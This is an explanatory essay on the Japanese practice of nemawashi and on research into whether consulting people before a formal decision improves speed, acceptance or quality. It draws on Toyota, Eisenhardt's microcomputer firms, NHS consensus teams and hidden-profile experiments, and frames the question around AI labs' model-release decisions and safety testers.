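# Nemawashi and AI release decisions: does consulting people before the formal decision make it better?

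## What is nemawashi, and how does a decision pass through it?

Nemawashi (根回し) is the Japanese practice of discussing a proposal informally, mostly one-on-one, with the people it concerns before anyone makes a formal decision. Japanese companies usually follow it with ringi, in which a written proposal circulates for approval. Does consulting people this way make the decision better, or only slower and more comfortable? The question now matters to companies that build AI models, which must decide whether to release each model, when, and with what safeguards. Their safety staff test models for dangerous abilities and advise on whether they are safe to use. If executives consult these staff only after announcing a launch date, even a sound objection is hard to act on. Nobody has studied nemawashi inside an AI lab, so the evidence has to come from research on other organisations, experiments,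 and what happened around particular releases.

*Nemawashi* (Machizawa, 2013), an entry in an encyclopedia of cross-cultural psychology, traces the word to the transplanting of trees, with *ne* meaning root and *mawashi* meaning turning around. Japanese growers still use the word literally. According to Ehime Prefecture's *林業* ("Forestry"), a guide to the month's work, a tree with a trunk five centimetres or more across needs nemawashi six months to a year before it is moved. The grower digs a circle around the tree, five times as wide as the base of the trunk, cuts most of the roots and strips the bark from some others. Fine new roots sprout near the wounds and help the tree take root better in its new place.

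Japan Intercultural Consulting's *Defining Nemawashi* compares an organisation to a tree's root system, in which each part gets separate attention. The comparison also suggests that the decision may already have been made, because a gardener prepares the roots after deciding to move the tree.

### One proposal, from the first conversation to the last stamp

Nguyen's master's thesis, *Transferability of Consensus Decision-Making Practice from a Japanese Multinational Corporation* (2018), describes how a Japanese energy company of nearly 200 employees makes decisions in Tokyo and in its Hanoi office. When Nguyen asked the staff for an example, they described how the company had decided to let Nguyen interview them.

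The person in Hanoi who received the request became its initiator. The initiator talked first to teammates and a supervisor, then to middle managers in informal meetings, and so on up to the country manager. The country manager was in favour but asked whether Nguyen planned the same interview at other companies in Hanoi, and if so, at how many. The initiator passed the question on and meanwhile telephoned a counterpart at headquarters in Tokyo, who began the same round of conversations there. The corporate planning unit in Tokyo required that the thesis not name the company or include anything that would identify it, and Nguyen agreed by email. Because the company's reputation was at stake, the initiator also had to win over the parent group, which asked for a fuller breakdown of the interview questions, and Nguyen sent more detail.

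The initiator wrote the proposal down only after these conversations. The document, a ringi-sho, went to the general affairs and corporate planning departments in Hanoi and then in Tokyo, and was stamped, numbered and filed. The conversations had taken two weeks, and the paperwork took one because the people reading it had already discussed the contents. As a result of the amendment they secured, the finished thesis does not name the company.

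The initiator first has to find everyone concerned. Japan Intercultural Consulting's *A nemawashi how-to*, written in 2010 for people who deal with Japanese firms, warns that many employees weigh in on each decision and that an outsider cannot easily tell who has the most influence. A careful sponsor therefore holds small meetings until they have spoken to everyone likely to influence the decision. Middle managers do much of this work. Reshef's *Decision Making in Japanese Organizations*, drawing on material from Japan's external trade organisation, describes a typical middle manager as having spent 15 to 20 years in the company and rotated through several departments. A manager with that experience knows who will object. A department that is left out may start a serious conflict, and a senior person who first hears of a proposal in the formal meeting may reject it for that reason alone.

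The conversation can happen at a desk, in a lift, over dinner, on a golf course, or in a "pre-meeting" where participants work through anything controversial before the larger meeting. AllAboutLean's *The Soft Power of the Toyota Production System* points out that someone who rejects an idea in front of everybody loses face by changing their mind later, while a refusal made privately, over small talk, is easier to take back. Machizawa expects the person doing the consulting to sense objections that nobody states openly, and a Japanese project officer told Nguyen that even native speakers struggle with this, since silence can mean yes.

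After each conversation the sponsor revises the proposal and goes on to the next person, or back to the last one. The ringi-sho comes at the end of these conversations, although it can start before all of them are finished. Japan Intercultural Consulting's *How do the Japanese put in their two cents* describes it as a single large page on which the originator must fit the whole case. In Reshef's example of a large expenditure, the division that wants the money drafts the page, an administrative section routes it to the other divisions concerned, they revise and approve it, and the board of directors adds its seals and sends it back for action. If a formal meeting takes place, it confirms what people settled several weeks earlier, though a visitor who attends only that meeting will probably think the decision is made there.

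Nguyen's interviewees described some exceptions to the full procedure. Staff do not use it for stationery or business trips, and in an urgent case they can supply the ringi-sho afterwards, but they insisted that even then they never skip the nemawashi. When a senior manager at this company has an idea, the manager discusses it with junior staff and lets them propose it, so a proposal that appears to come from junior staff may have started with a senior manager.

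### Who decides

Nguyen's interviewees said that not everyone has to agree. The initiator tries for as much agreement as possible, people who disagree explain why, and their colleagues look for a way to meet the objection. If they can't find one, the final approver decides, with access to the comments on both sides. Internal rules make a general manager the final approver for entertainment expenses of up to 100,000 yen, and the chief executive for sums between one and five million yen. Section heads at this company stamp the ringi-sho whether they are for or against it. Japan Intercultural Consulting, however, treats the personal seal as a sign of approval, so practice varies.

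An everyday example helps distinguish the terms. Maya holds the lease on a flat she shares with two friends, and she wants to get a dog.

*Prior consultation* means that she asks her friends for information and objections while she can still change her mind, but the choice remains hers. *Consensus* means that everyone she asked agrees with the plan, or agrees not to oppose it. A *veto* is one person's power to stop the plan. Her friends don't have a veto, but the landlord does if the lease requires permission for pets.

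*Decision quality* is how well Maya used the information and options she had when she chose, regardless of how things turn out. If one friend has an allergy and Maya never asked, she decided badly, even if the allergy turns out to be mild and the dog delightful. *Acceptance* is how willing the friends are to carry out the decision, in this case by walking the dog on wet mornings. A decision can have one without the other, as when all three are enthusiastic about a plan that none of them has thought through, or when the plan is sensible but nobody is willing to walk the dog.

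The *point of commitment* is the moment after which a decision becomes much harder to change. For Maya it is the day the dog comes home, or a little earlier if she has already promised the shelter. She can still ask her friends what they think after that, but this no longer counts as consulting them in the sense used here.

Nemawashi is consultation before a formal decision. Its practitioners aim for consensus, but in their companies a final approver still makes the formal choice. Nobody has an official veto, though some people come close to having an unofficial one. The how-to advises sponsors to consider completely reworking or dropping an idea if an important person strongly resists it, but gives no such advice about resistance from anyone else.

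### Agreeing on the question, or on an answer

English-language writers use the idea of Japanese consensus for two different things. The older account comes from the management writer Peter Drucker, in a March 1971 essay in the *Harvard Business Review*. He expected American executives to suspect that decision by consensus must end in dithering or in a compromise that solves nothing, and he answered that Japanese institutions could change course sharply. For example, Toyo Rayon, Japan's largest maker of man-made fibres, made only rayon until the mid-1950s. When it switched to synthetics, it closed its rayon mills overnight, although the Japanese employment system did not allow it to lay off a single worker.

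According to Drucker, Westerners and Japanese mean different things by a decision. Westerners mean the answer to a question, while Japanese managers think the important part is defining the question, which includes asking whether a decision is needed at all and, if so, what it is about. People seek consensus on that first and avoid mentioning what the answer might be, because once they have taken sides, any outcome is a victory for some and a defeat for others. When they agree that a change is necessary, top management refers the matter to what Drucker called the "appropriate people". By then everyone knows which approach each group favours, so top management in effect chooses the answer when it chooses the group.

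In one of his two business examples, a Japanese company received a joint venture proposal from an American firm it knew well. Its managers first asked, without discussing the venture, whether they needed to change the basic direction of their business. They concluded that they did, and decided to leave several old lines of business and enter new ones. The joint venture then became one part of the new strategy.

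The other illustration is a licensing agreement. Every few months a new Japanese delegation arrives, takes copious notes as if it had never heard of the subject, and goes home. The Western partner suspects the Japanese company is stalling. Drucker's explanation is that the company is bringing in, group by group, the people who will have to carry out the agreement. Reaching the agreement may take three years. Within four weeks of reaching it, the Japanese side is ready to start production, asks for information and staff that its partner has not prepared, and complains of delay.

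These are anecdotes from Drucker, a consultant, who named neither party to the licence and called the timings typical without giving a count of cases. He also drew a sharper contrast between Japan and the West than others do. Reshef finds that Japanese and Western firms differ mainly in degree, and that some Japanese companies still run by their founders decide in a Western way. Drucker thought the method too cumbersome except for large matters, but the Hanoi office spent three weeks using it to handle a student's interview request. Drucker conceded that the method can produce a wrong answer, citing Japan's decision to go to war with the United States in 1941.

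In the version of nemawashi that consultants teach to business visitors, the sponsor has a plan before consulting anyone. The how-to guide gives the goal as persuasion. The sponsor explains the plan and finds out whether the listener hates it, likes parts of it, or can suggest improvements. Machizawa's steps are similar. The facilitator sounds people out and, if most of them agree and consensus looks reachable, tries to persuade the rest, often by appealing to camaraderie and loyalty to the group.

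The two procedures put an objector in very different positions. Under Drucker's procedure, the objector speaks before anybody has committed to an answer. "We don't need to do this" and "the real problem is somewhere else" are then direct replies to the question under discussion, and nobody is defeated if they prevail. Under the persuasion procedure, the objector is an obstacle to somebody's plan. The sponsor may well amend the plan, as the energy company's initiator did over confidentiality, but getting it dropped is harder, and rank matters a good deal. An appeal to loyalty may also win the objector's agreement without resolving the doubt. Machizawa lists group pressure against frank disagreement among the drawbacks of the practice. At an AI lab, a safety tester might be asked "what would we need to know before we released a model like this?" under Drucker's procedure, and "we launch on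 the twelfth, can you live with it?" under the persuasion procedure.

Actual nemawashi probably mixes the two. Drucker wrote that nobody mentions an answer, but a few paragraphs later he praised the process for showing where resistance lies and leaving time to persuade dissenters or win them over with small concessions. Nguyen's main example is mostly persuasion, but in another case from the same office, objections kept a branch open. Headquarters wanted to close the branch, in Ho Chi Minh City, to save money after a project was suspended, and the Hanoi staff, who knew the local situation better, argued against it. On other matters, such as anti-corruption policy, headquarters gave the staff no choice. Knowing that a process is called nemawashi is therefore little help in judging how much an objection can achieve. It is more useful to know whether an answer already existed when the conversations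 began and whether the person asking was free to give it up.

### Toyota's rule

Many Western managers know nemawashi through Toyota. Toyota UK's *What is nemawashi?* calls it the first step in making a decision, when the company shares information and seeks employees' opinions. The better-known formula is the thirteenth principle Liker drew from Toyota's practice in *The 14 Principles of the Toyota Way*: "Make decisions slowly by consensus, thoroughly considering all options; implement decisions rapidly".

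Liker's version of nemawashi falls between the two above. People discuss possible solutions as well as problems from the start, but the group should thoroughly consider several solutions before settling on one. He claims two benefits, which need separate evidence. Consultation widens the search for solutions, which would improve decision quality, and it makes quick implementation easier, which depends largely on acceptance.

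The rule about slow consensus is now less prominent. The contents list in McGraw-Hill's *The Toyota Way, Second Edition* still has fourteen principles, but none is titled for slow consensus, and the thirteenth is now about aligned goals. In the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Diving Deeper into The Toyota Way with Jeff Liker* (2021), Liker explained that the thirteenth principle covers hoshin kanri, a method by which each level of the company works out its goals and plans in discussion with the level above. People still talk things through before committing, but they now discuss a set of goals rather than a single proposal.

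The figures people quote for the rule come from the first edition of *The Toyota Way* (Liker, 2003), which opens its chapter on the rule with a comparison by Alex Warren, a former senior vice president of Toyota's manufacturing company in Kentucky. For a project that has to be fully in place within a year, Warren says, a typical American company plans for about three months, starts to implement, runs into all sorts of problems and spends the rest of the year correcting them. He says Toyota plans for nine to ten months, tests the plan on a small scale, for instance in pilot production, and finishes at the end of the year with almost nothing left to fix.

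This is one executive's impression of his former employer and its rivals, and researchers have since tested the claim about speed more rigorously. In Warren's comparison, both companies take the full year, but they divide the time differently and have different amounts of repair work left at the end. If a company commits to a plan when it starts implementing it, the American company commits after about three months and Toyota after nine or ten. An engineer who discovers a serious flaw in month six can therefore raise it before Toyota commits, but at the American company implementation has already begun and changing the plan is expensive.

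## Does consulting first make an organisation faster or slower?

Whether Toyota looks slow depends on when the clock stops. If it stops at the decision, the long planning in Warren's comparison looks very slow, but if it stops when the new process works, Toyota is no later than its American rivals. A fair comparison has to include the time people spend deciding, the time they spend carrying out the decision, and the time they spend putting mistakes right:

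total time = deciding + implementing + (chance of rework × length of rework)

Rework doesn't always happen, so the last term is an average. A 50% chance of 12 extra weeks counts as 6 weeks.

Suppose a hospital wants new software for ordering blood tests. If a manager picks a system alone, deciding takes 2 weeks and installing it takes 8. There is also a 50% chance that the laboratory needs something the system can't do, which takes 12 weeks to fix. On average the project takes 2 + 8 + 0.5 × 12 = 16 weeks. If the manager first talks to the wards and the laboratory, deciding takes 6 weeks, but installation also takes 6 because nobody is surprised by the system, and the chance of this problem falls to 10%. The average is then 6 + 6 + 0.1 × 12 = 13.2 weeks.

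These numbers are invented, and different numbers could reverse the result. Consultation here adds four weeks of deciding and saves two weeks of installing, so it adds two weeks overall, before any rework. It also lowers the chance of rework by 40 percentage points, so it saves time on average only if the rework takes more than five weeks, since 0.4 × 5 = 2. At exactly five weeks, both projects average 12.5 weeks. If the laboratory's problem took only two weeks to fix, the manager who asked nobody would finish in 11 weeks on average and the manager who consulted in 12.2.

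The time saved also depends on how many flaws people catch in the conversations. If the laboratory staff miss the problem, or notice it and keep quiet, the chance of rework might fall only from 50% to 40%. Consultation would then save time only if rework took more than 20 weeks.

Half the time nothing goes wrong, and the manager who asked nobody finishes in 10 weeks. The manager who consulted always takes at least 12. People inside a company who look only at the projects that went well may wrongly conclude that consultation wastes two weeks.

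The formula also leaves out any harm that a bad decision does before someone corrects it, and it applies only if the decision can be corrected. An AI company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published for anyone to download.

### How long it takes to decide

Many management researchers thought that decisions take longer when more people have a say in them. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, cites earlier advice to decide autocratically when speed is essential. To see whether fast companies worked that way, Eisenhardt studied ten major decisions at eight microcomputer firms with 50 to 500 employees. The study took place in 1984 and 1985, when the technology was changing quickly and IBM had recently entered the market.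 The researchers interviewed the members of each firm's top management team and combined their accounts into a timeline.

Four of the firms took between six weeks and four months over each decision, and the other four took between 6 and 18 months. Eisenhardt measured from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, until the team committed to act, so these figures cover only the first term of the formula. The ten durations average 2.4 months for the fast firms and 12 for the slow ones, slightly less than the 2.8 and 14 months Eisenhardt reports.

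The chief executives of the fast teams still asked everyone on the team for advice, then relied most on one or two experienced colleagues, whom Eisenhardt calls counselors. The fast teams also used more information than the slow teams, mostly current figures on orders, cash and engineering schedules. One of the slow teams, by contrast, spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends.

They also considered several options at once. A firm that Eisenhardt calls Zap needed cash, so its executives negotiated with several possible partners while looking into bank loans, venture capital and a public share offering. When their preferred partner withdrew, the president quickly made a deal with the second choice. At another firm, Presidential, executives spent nine months on one product option, and when it collapsed they needed five more months to find another.

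Eisenhardt found no link between the amount of conflict in a team and its speed. Fast and slow teams differed in how they ended disagreements. All four fast teams used a procedure that one vice president called "consensus with qualification". The team first tries to reach a decision everyone agrees on. If it can't, the chief executive hears the whole team and then decides, often together with the vice president responsible for the area.

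At Forefront, for instance, some executives wanted a new product to counter a competitor. Others feared it would take engineers away from a more innovative design, and a third group preferred to extend an existing product. The executives held a series of meetings, and the chief executive decided at one of them. Some of the vice presidents still disagreed. The decision took two months.

Presidential's executives, by contrast, waited until everybody agreed. They argued for a year about whether to develop a product with an American partner, and stopped only when several vice presidents who opposed the plan left the firm. The head of research and development said that working by consensus "essentially gave everyone veto power".

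At Nguyen's energy company, a final approver makes the decision if someone still objects, which is close to consensus with qualification. Eisenhardt's evidence suggests that waiting for unanimity takes much longer than asking for advice.

Asking too late can also be slow. The chief executive of Alpha worked alone on one product idea for most of a year and then presented it formally to the team, which unanimously opposed it. With the annual meeting less than a month away, the chief executive thought of a different product and imposed it without consulting anyone. A few conversations in the first month would probably have revealed the opposition. At Triumph, a new chief executive spent the first two weeks or so talking to people throughout the firm. By the end of six weeks the team had chosen a new strategy and a new product, scheduled three product releases and rewritten the budget for the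 coming year, whereas Omicron took 18 months just to settle its strategy.

Ten decisions are too few to establish how much time any of these habits saves. The four fast firms shared several habits, so their speed may have come from good financial data or capable managers more than from the way they consulted. Eisenhardt also reports that the fast firms performed better, but calls the evidence "tenuous", and being in trouble may itself slow a firm's decisions. "Everyone" at these firms meant the handful of executives on the top team, and nemawashi across a dozen departments involves many more conversations. Still, four firms heard everyone and decided quickly, which is enough to refute the claim that a leader has to choose between the two.

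### Ten years of consensus in the British health service

The British National Health Service (NHS) tried something closer to Presidential's method on a much larger scale. A reorganisation in 1974 put each district's health services under a six-member management team: an administrator, a finance officer, a nursing officer, a medical officer, and two part-time members elected by the local hospital specialists and general practitioners. Officially, decisions needed "the agreement of each of the team members", which gave all six a veto.

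Schulz and Harrison (1984) explain in *Consensus Management in the British National Health Service* that this was partly a political compromise. Nurses, medical officers and the doctors' organisations opposed putting an administrator in charge, and neither doctors nor administrators could accept a medical chief executive.

In early 1981 the two researchers surveyed the teams in 19 English districts, interviewing 106 of their 114 members. Deadlock was rare. Most teams could remember only one or two occasions since 1974 when they had failed to agree and the health authority above them had to decide. Members seldom felt strongly enough to hold out, and when they did, they could usually persuade the others or find common ground. Sometimes a team asked the authority's chairman to mediate.

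But delay was the members' most frequent complaint. Some teams met for three hours every other week and others for more than nine hours every week. Members often reported that colleagues who should have refused a request themselves brought it to the team instead, so that the team would have to say no. In one meeting the doctors argued that district nurses should not get two-way radios until general practitioners could have them too. New teams also needed up to two years to learn to work together, and during that time many members tried so hard to get along that they glossed over the real issues.

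Schulz and Harrison blame most of the delay on the structure of the service. In many districts the management team was the lowest level at which doctors, nurses and administrators formally made decisions together, so even small disputes went to it. Teams that had already set up joint management lower down reported better coordination. Their explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not follow individual decisions from start to finish, and they had no comparison group of districts with a single manager. Their survey therefore can't show how many weeks the veto added, or whether a chief executive would have decided faster.

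Most members wanted to keep the arrangement. Of the 79 who answered the question, only 17 preferred the old system or some other one. Some would have liked a chief executive if they could have the job, but were not confident that anyone else who got it would be good. The advantage members mentioned most often was better decisions, followed by greater commitment to carrying them out. They were judging their own committees, and people who had to wait for those committees might have answered differently.

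An observer who regularly attended such meetings wrote in HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, that teams whose members were aligned made good decisions quickly, but that bad personal relations often led to stalemate. A veto does little harm among people who trust each other, but one uncooperative member can use it to block every decision.

In February 1983 the government asked Roy Griffiths, the managing director of the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, to review how the National Health Service was managed. According to *Searching for the people in charge*, a history of the inquiry, Griffiths and three other businessmen worked quickly and without open consultation. The Health Foundation, a British health charity, recalls the report's most famous line, in which Florence Nightingale walks the corridors with her lamp, looking for whoever is in charge.

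In October the responsible minister, Norman Fowler, presented the findings to Parliament. According to Hansard (1983), the official record of debates, the inquiry found that consensus management could lead to "lowest common denominator decisions" and long delays, and that the service too rarely placed responsibility on one person. Fowler wanted each authority to start introducing a general manager from April 1984. The manager would settle disagreements, initiate action and follow it up. One member of Parliament called management by consensus a contradiction in terms, but Fowler still hoped to "harness the best" of it by seeking the opinions of the people concerned. A manager who did what Fowler described would be practising something like consensus with qualification.

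Schulz and Harrison mention academic and parliamentary critics who disagreed with the diagnosis. These critics thought the faults came from the distribution of power within the service, and pointed out that health systems without consensus teams had similar problems. The end of the experiment shows that ministers and their advisers thought the teams too slow, but neither they nor the critics had measured how long the teams took.

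### Does agreement speed up the work?

Drucker and Liker both concede that consultation slows the decision but claim that it speeds up implementation. In the hospital example, the time taken falls from 8 weeks to 6. There is little evidence for such a saving.

Pascale (1978), in *Communication and decision making across cultures*, compared American firms in the United States with Japanese firms there and in Japan. The companies were quite similar, and the Japanese subsidiaries in America had adopted many American practices. This casts some doubt on the idea that American and Japanese companies are run in opposite ways.

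In a related study of 26 companies in ten industries, Pascale paired Japanese-run subsidiaries in the United States with American firms. Managers at the Japanese-run firms consulted more and rated the quality of implementation more highly. On objective measures of productivity, however, the best performers were an almost equal mix of Japanese and American companies. Both the Japanese and the American high performers made extensive efforts to get input from lower levels before deciding, and were willing to spend a lot of time studying an issue before committing themselves.

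This is encouraging for prior consultation, but it doesn't help the case for crediting Japanese culture. Implementation that is perceived as better isn't necessarily faster, and managers who have spent weeks consulting people may be inclined to think that it went well. The productivity comparison doesn't depend on managers' perceptions, but successful companies have more time to listen to their staff, so a correlation across 26 firms can't show whether consultation improved their performance or resulted from it.

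Dooley, Fryxell and Judge (2000), in *Belaboring the Not-So-Obvious*, studied implementation more directly, in 68 hospital decision-making teams. Teams that reached more consensus were more committed to the decision, and more committed teams tended to implement decisions more successfully but more slowly. They may work more carefully, or may insist on finishing parts that a less committed team would drop, but a correlation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

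If implementation is no faster after consultation, any time saved has to come from less rework. Suppose the hospital in the example needs 8 weeks to install its software whether or not the manager consulted anyone. The project then averages 15.2 weeks with consultation, compared with 16 without it, but rework now has to take more than 10 weeks for consultation to save time. If installation takes 9 weeks after consultation, the average rises to 16.2 weeks, which is slower than consulting nobody.

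Later research on agreement and performance is also mixed. *Strategic alignment* (Walter, Kellermanns and colleagues, 2013) reviews studies that found a positive link, a partial link or none. A 2011 meta-analysis of earlier studies found a positive relationship on average, but the results varied a lot between studies. Walter and colleagues also surveyed 349 academics in 63 departments of one American university. Agreement made more difference in departments whose priorities were poorly suited to their circumstances, and very little in the others, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

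These researchers measured whether people agreed, but not how they came to agree. Colleagues may share priorities because someone consulted them, because they have worked together for 20 years, or because the dissenters left, as happened at Presidential. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about nemawashi, and they concern general performance more than speed.

Recent timings from Japanese companies would help, since Pascale's comparisons are nearly fifty years old. Nguyen's 2018 case is newer, but it concerns a student's request for interviews, and nobody timed the same company handling a similar request without nemawashi.

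### Toyota's late decisions

The best-known argument that slower decisions reduce rework comes from research on how Toyota designs cars, which Ward, Liker and colleagues published in 1995 as *The Second Toyota Paradox* in *MIT Sloan Management Review*. (The first paradox was Toyota's production system, with habits that look wasteful but are efficient, such as letting any worker stop the line.) Toyota's engineers delayed design decisions, gave suppliers firm specifications very late and built large numbers of prototypes. Yet Toyota developed new cars at least as quickly as its competitors, and possibly faster than any of them.

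*Toyota's Principles of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering*, a follow-up by Sobek, Ward and Liker in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains how this could work. Most carmakers choose one design early and then revise it. The stylists draw a body, the other departments criticise it, and the stylists change the drawing. Each change forces somebody else to redo their analysis. This process may never reach a design that suits everyone. Hundreds of engineers told the researchers that it often doesn't, and that the team stops when it runs out of time.

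At Toyota, each department works out a range of designs it could accept. The departments then look for the overlap between their ranges and narrow it step by step as test results come in, committing to a design only once they have established that it is feasible. Once a department has narrowed its range, it promises to stay within it except in extreme circumstances, so the factory can start preparing its tools without much fear that the design will change.

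Toyota typically develops two or three full-size clay models of a new car at once while its engineers check whether the factory could build each design. Most competitors pick one style, make one full-size model and go straight to detailed design. Toyota's production engineers also keep a checklist of what the factory can currently make, and they send the latest version to the product engineer when a new design begins.

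The checklist is a form of prior consultation that happens particularly early. The production engineer states the factory's limits before there is a drawing to object to, so nobody has to defend a favourite design or admit defeat. This is closer to Drucker's account of nemawashi than to the version in which a sponsor goes round persuading people. Toyota also spent less time talking to its suppliers than the large American carmakers did, with fewer and shorter meetings. The process doesn't depend on unanimity, because a chief engineer responsible for the whole car controls how fast the options narrow and settles disagreements between departments.

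Sobek, Ward and Liker acknowledge that the opposite approach sometimes works. They cite a case study of car climate-control systems, which suggested that starting with one design and revising it may be best when feedback comes quickly, rework is cheap and the first guess is good. In the 1990s Microsoft's programmers assembled their code into a working program weekly or even daily, so they could catch and correct mistakes early. Their rework took less than the five weeks in the hospital example. A carmaker would find a mistake much harder to correct after cutting the steel dies for its body panels.

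To gather evidence on Toyota for the first article, the researchers asked 15 suppliers about 18 product lines and interviewed managers and engineers at Toyota and other carmakers. They did almost as many interviews at Toyota as at all the other carmakers combined, and the people they interviewed elsewhere were generally less senior.

They also warn in MIT Sloan Management Review that development times are hard to compare, because companies start the clock at different points. Toyota's engineers claimed that Chrysler's engineers had worked on the car body for twice as long before management approved the project and the official clock started. Readers were sceptical of the more startling examples, such as Toyota considering as many as twenty styling alternatives for a car. The follow-up explains that these were extremes and "not averages".

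The team's theory also influenced its choice of Toyota. In 2021 Liker recalled for the Lean Enterprise Institute that Ward had arrived in Japan with the theory already worked out. People at Nissan and elsewhere had no idea what the visitors were talking about, but a general manager at Toyota drew Ward's process on the board almost exactly. A company found this way illustrates the theory well, but researchers still need to test whether the method is the reason for its success.

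Industry-wide figures also point to other causes. Clark and Fujimoto (1989), in *Lead Time in Automobile Product Development*, estimated that Japanese carmakers had a real advantage of about 12 months in developing a new car. But Ward and colleagues found the set-based method at Toyota and not at other Japanese carmakers, so it can hardly explain a lead the Japanese companies shared.

In the 1990s American and European firms made significant progress towards Japanese levels, according to *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry*, a follow-up to Clark and Fujimoto's research. They improved by changing how they used suppliers, how far they overlapped development phases, and how they managed projects. Overlapping phases does force departments to talk earlier, but the Western firms seem to have caught up a good deal without adopting either Toyota's method or nemawashi.

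None of these studies measured how far consultation lowers the chance of rework, which is the number that matters most in the hospital example. Eisenhardt timed decisions only until the team committed itself, before any rework could begin. Engineers told Ward and colleagues that late decisions prevented rework, but the researchers did not count how often it happened. To measure the effect, researchers would have to follow similar projects with and without early consultation, ideally assigned at random, and record how often each team had to redo work.

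## Does it produce better decisions, or only better accepted ones?

A company might want to consult people even if it saves no time, because they will accept the decision more readily or because the decision will be better. The case for the first reason is much stronger. In *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007) cite reviews showing that people who take part in a decision think it fairer, accept it more readily and feel more committed to it. Brodbeck and colleagues also conclude that groups often fail to use what their members know, even though people expect groups to decide better because their members know more between them.

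### Being heard

In research on fairness, *voice* means the chance to state one's view to the person who decides. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested whether its timing matters in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. They gave 179 students a task and a goal for how much of it to complete. Some students could comment on the goal before the experimenter set it, others only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, and those who never spoke rated it least fair. Their ratings of how much control they had followed the same order, at 3.26 for a say beforehand, 2.52 for a say afterwards and 1.68 for none.

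The students who commented after the goal was set could not influence it, but they still thought the procedure was fairer than the students who had no say did. People seem to value being heard even when it can't change the outcome. A manager who has already decided can win some goodwill by consulting people anyway, so goodwill is poor evidence that anyone's objection affected the decision.

The advantage of asking early is harder to interpret, because only the students who commented beforehand had their goal lowered, from 12 to 10. They spoke earlier, but they also got their way and had less work. To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers would have needed another group that spoke beforehand and kept the goal of 12.

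Asking people for their views and then changing nothing can also backfire. In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues described a "frustration effect", in which people who state their view and then get a bad result resent it more than people who were never asked. Being asked raises their hopes, or they suspect it was only for show. This didn't happen with the students who commented too late, but they went through the procedure only once, with an experimenter they had no history with. A safety tester who objects to five launches in a row, and never sees one change as a result, may well stop believing that the invitations to comment are sincere.

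### Facts that nobody holds alone

Fairness ratings can't show whether 10 was a better goal than 12. To measure decision quality, researchers need a problem with a right answer. They often use a *hidden profile*, in which people can find the best answer only by sharing facts that each of them alone knows.

Brodbeck and colleagues give a simple example. Three board members have to choose between buying company A and company B. There are six arguments for A and three for B, all equally strong, so A is the better purchase. All three members know every argument for B. Together they also know all six arguments for A, but each of them knows only two. Each member therefore sees three arguments for B and two for A, and if they vote without talking, they choose B unanimously.

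Suppose a colleague visits the three one by one and asks which company they prefer. She hears "B" three times and reports a consensus. If she instead asks what they know about each company, she collects all nine arguments and can see that A is better.

Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first experiment of this kind in 1985. According to *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 83% of their groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were scattered among them. In later experiments, with experienced professionals as well as students, the success rates of unaided groups were mostly between 0 and 30%.

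Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps. They asked students to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student read only six points about each candidate, selected to make the best one look worse than the others. The students saw three good points and three bad for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. They privately chose a favourite and handed back their sheets. The researchers then put them into groups of three according to their favourites, and told them that each member knew some things the others didn't and that one candidate was clearly the best. The analysis covers 135 groups.

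| Group members before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All three had read all the facts | 100% |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two preferred one wrong candidate, the third preferred another | 28% |
| Each preferred a different wrong candidate | 25% |
| Two preferred the same wrong candidate, the third preferred the right one | 65% |
| Two preferred different wrong candidates, the third preferred the right one | 59% |

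Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed from the start. One of the groups that agreed just compared favourites and mentioned no facts. An objection made for a bad reason may therefore still improve the decision, because the others have to explain themselves and bring up facts they would otherwise have left out.

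A lone supporter of the right candidate helped much more, but this comparison is less reliable because the researchers could not randomly assign who would prefer that candidate. In a pretest with the same partial facts, only about one student in nine preferred the right candidate, and such students may also have been better judges or more persuasive.

Stasser and Titus had also looked for a benefit from disagreement and found none. Their groups succeeded 12% of the time when members received facts meant to divide them, and 24% when the facts favored the same wrong option for everyone. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that the facts often didn't divide people as planned. At most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended mix of preferences, whereas in the pilot experiment the researchers checked each student's preference before forming the groups.

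### Asking people where they stand

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues blame much of the failure on "premature preference negotiation". Members say which option they favour, see which one most of them prefer, and start negotiating an agreement before they have gone through the facts. In a hidden profile most first preferences are wrong, so an agreement based on them will probably be wrong too.

Hearing other people's preferences also does harm by itself. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) reports four experiments. In the first three, some participants saw made-up preferences that supposedly came from the rest of their group, and others saw none. *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010) explains that the participants then read all the information the other members had received, which was enough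 to identify the best job candidate. Those who had seen the preferences still chose worse, because they paid less attention to the information, whether or not one of the preferences was for the right candidate. The result was the same in the fourth experiment, in which 60 groups met face to face. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions start with an exchange of preferences.

One-to-one lobbying can have the same effect. In the persuasion version of nemawashi, the sponsor has a strong incentive to mention who already supports the plan. A department head who hears "finance and sales are both happy" learns what those departments prefer, but not why. Finance may know something important about the costs that the sponsor doesn't pass on or that never comes up. Another experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt suggests that the problem grows as support builds. People in the majority were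 more biased towards their own preference than people in the minority when judging facts that only one person held, and they were less likely to find the right answer. An engineer with an awkward test result is therefore probably better off raising it with the first person the sponsor approaches than with the eighth.

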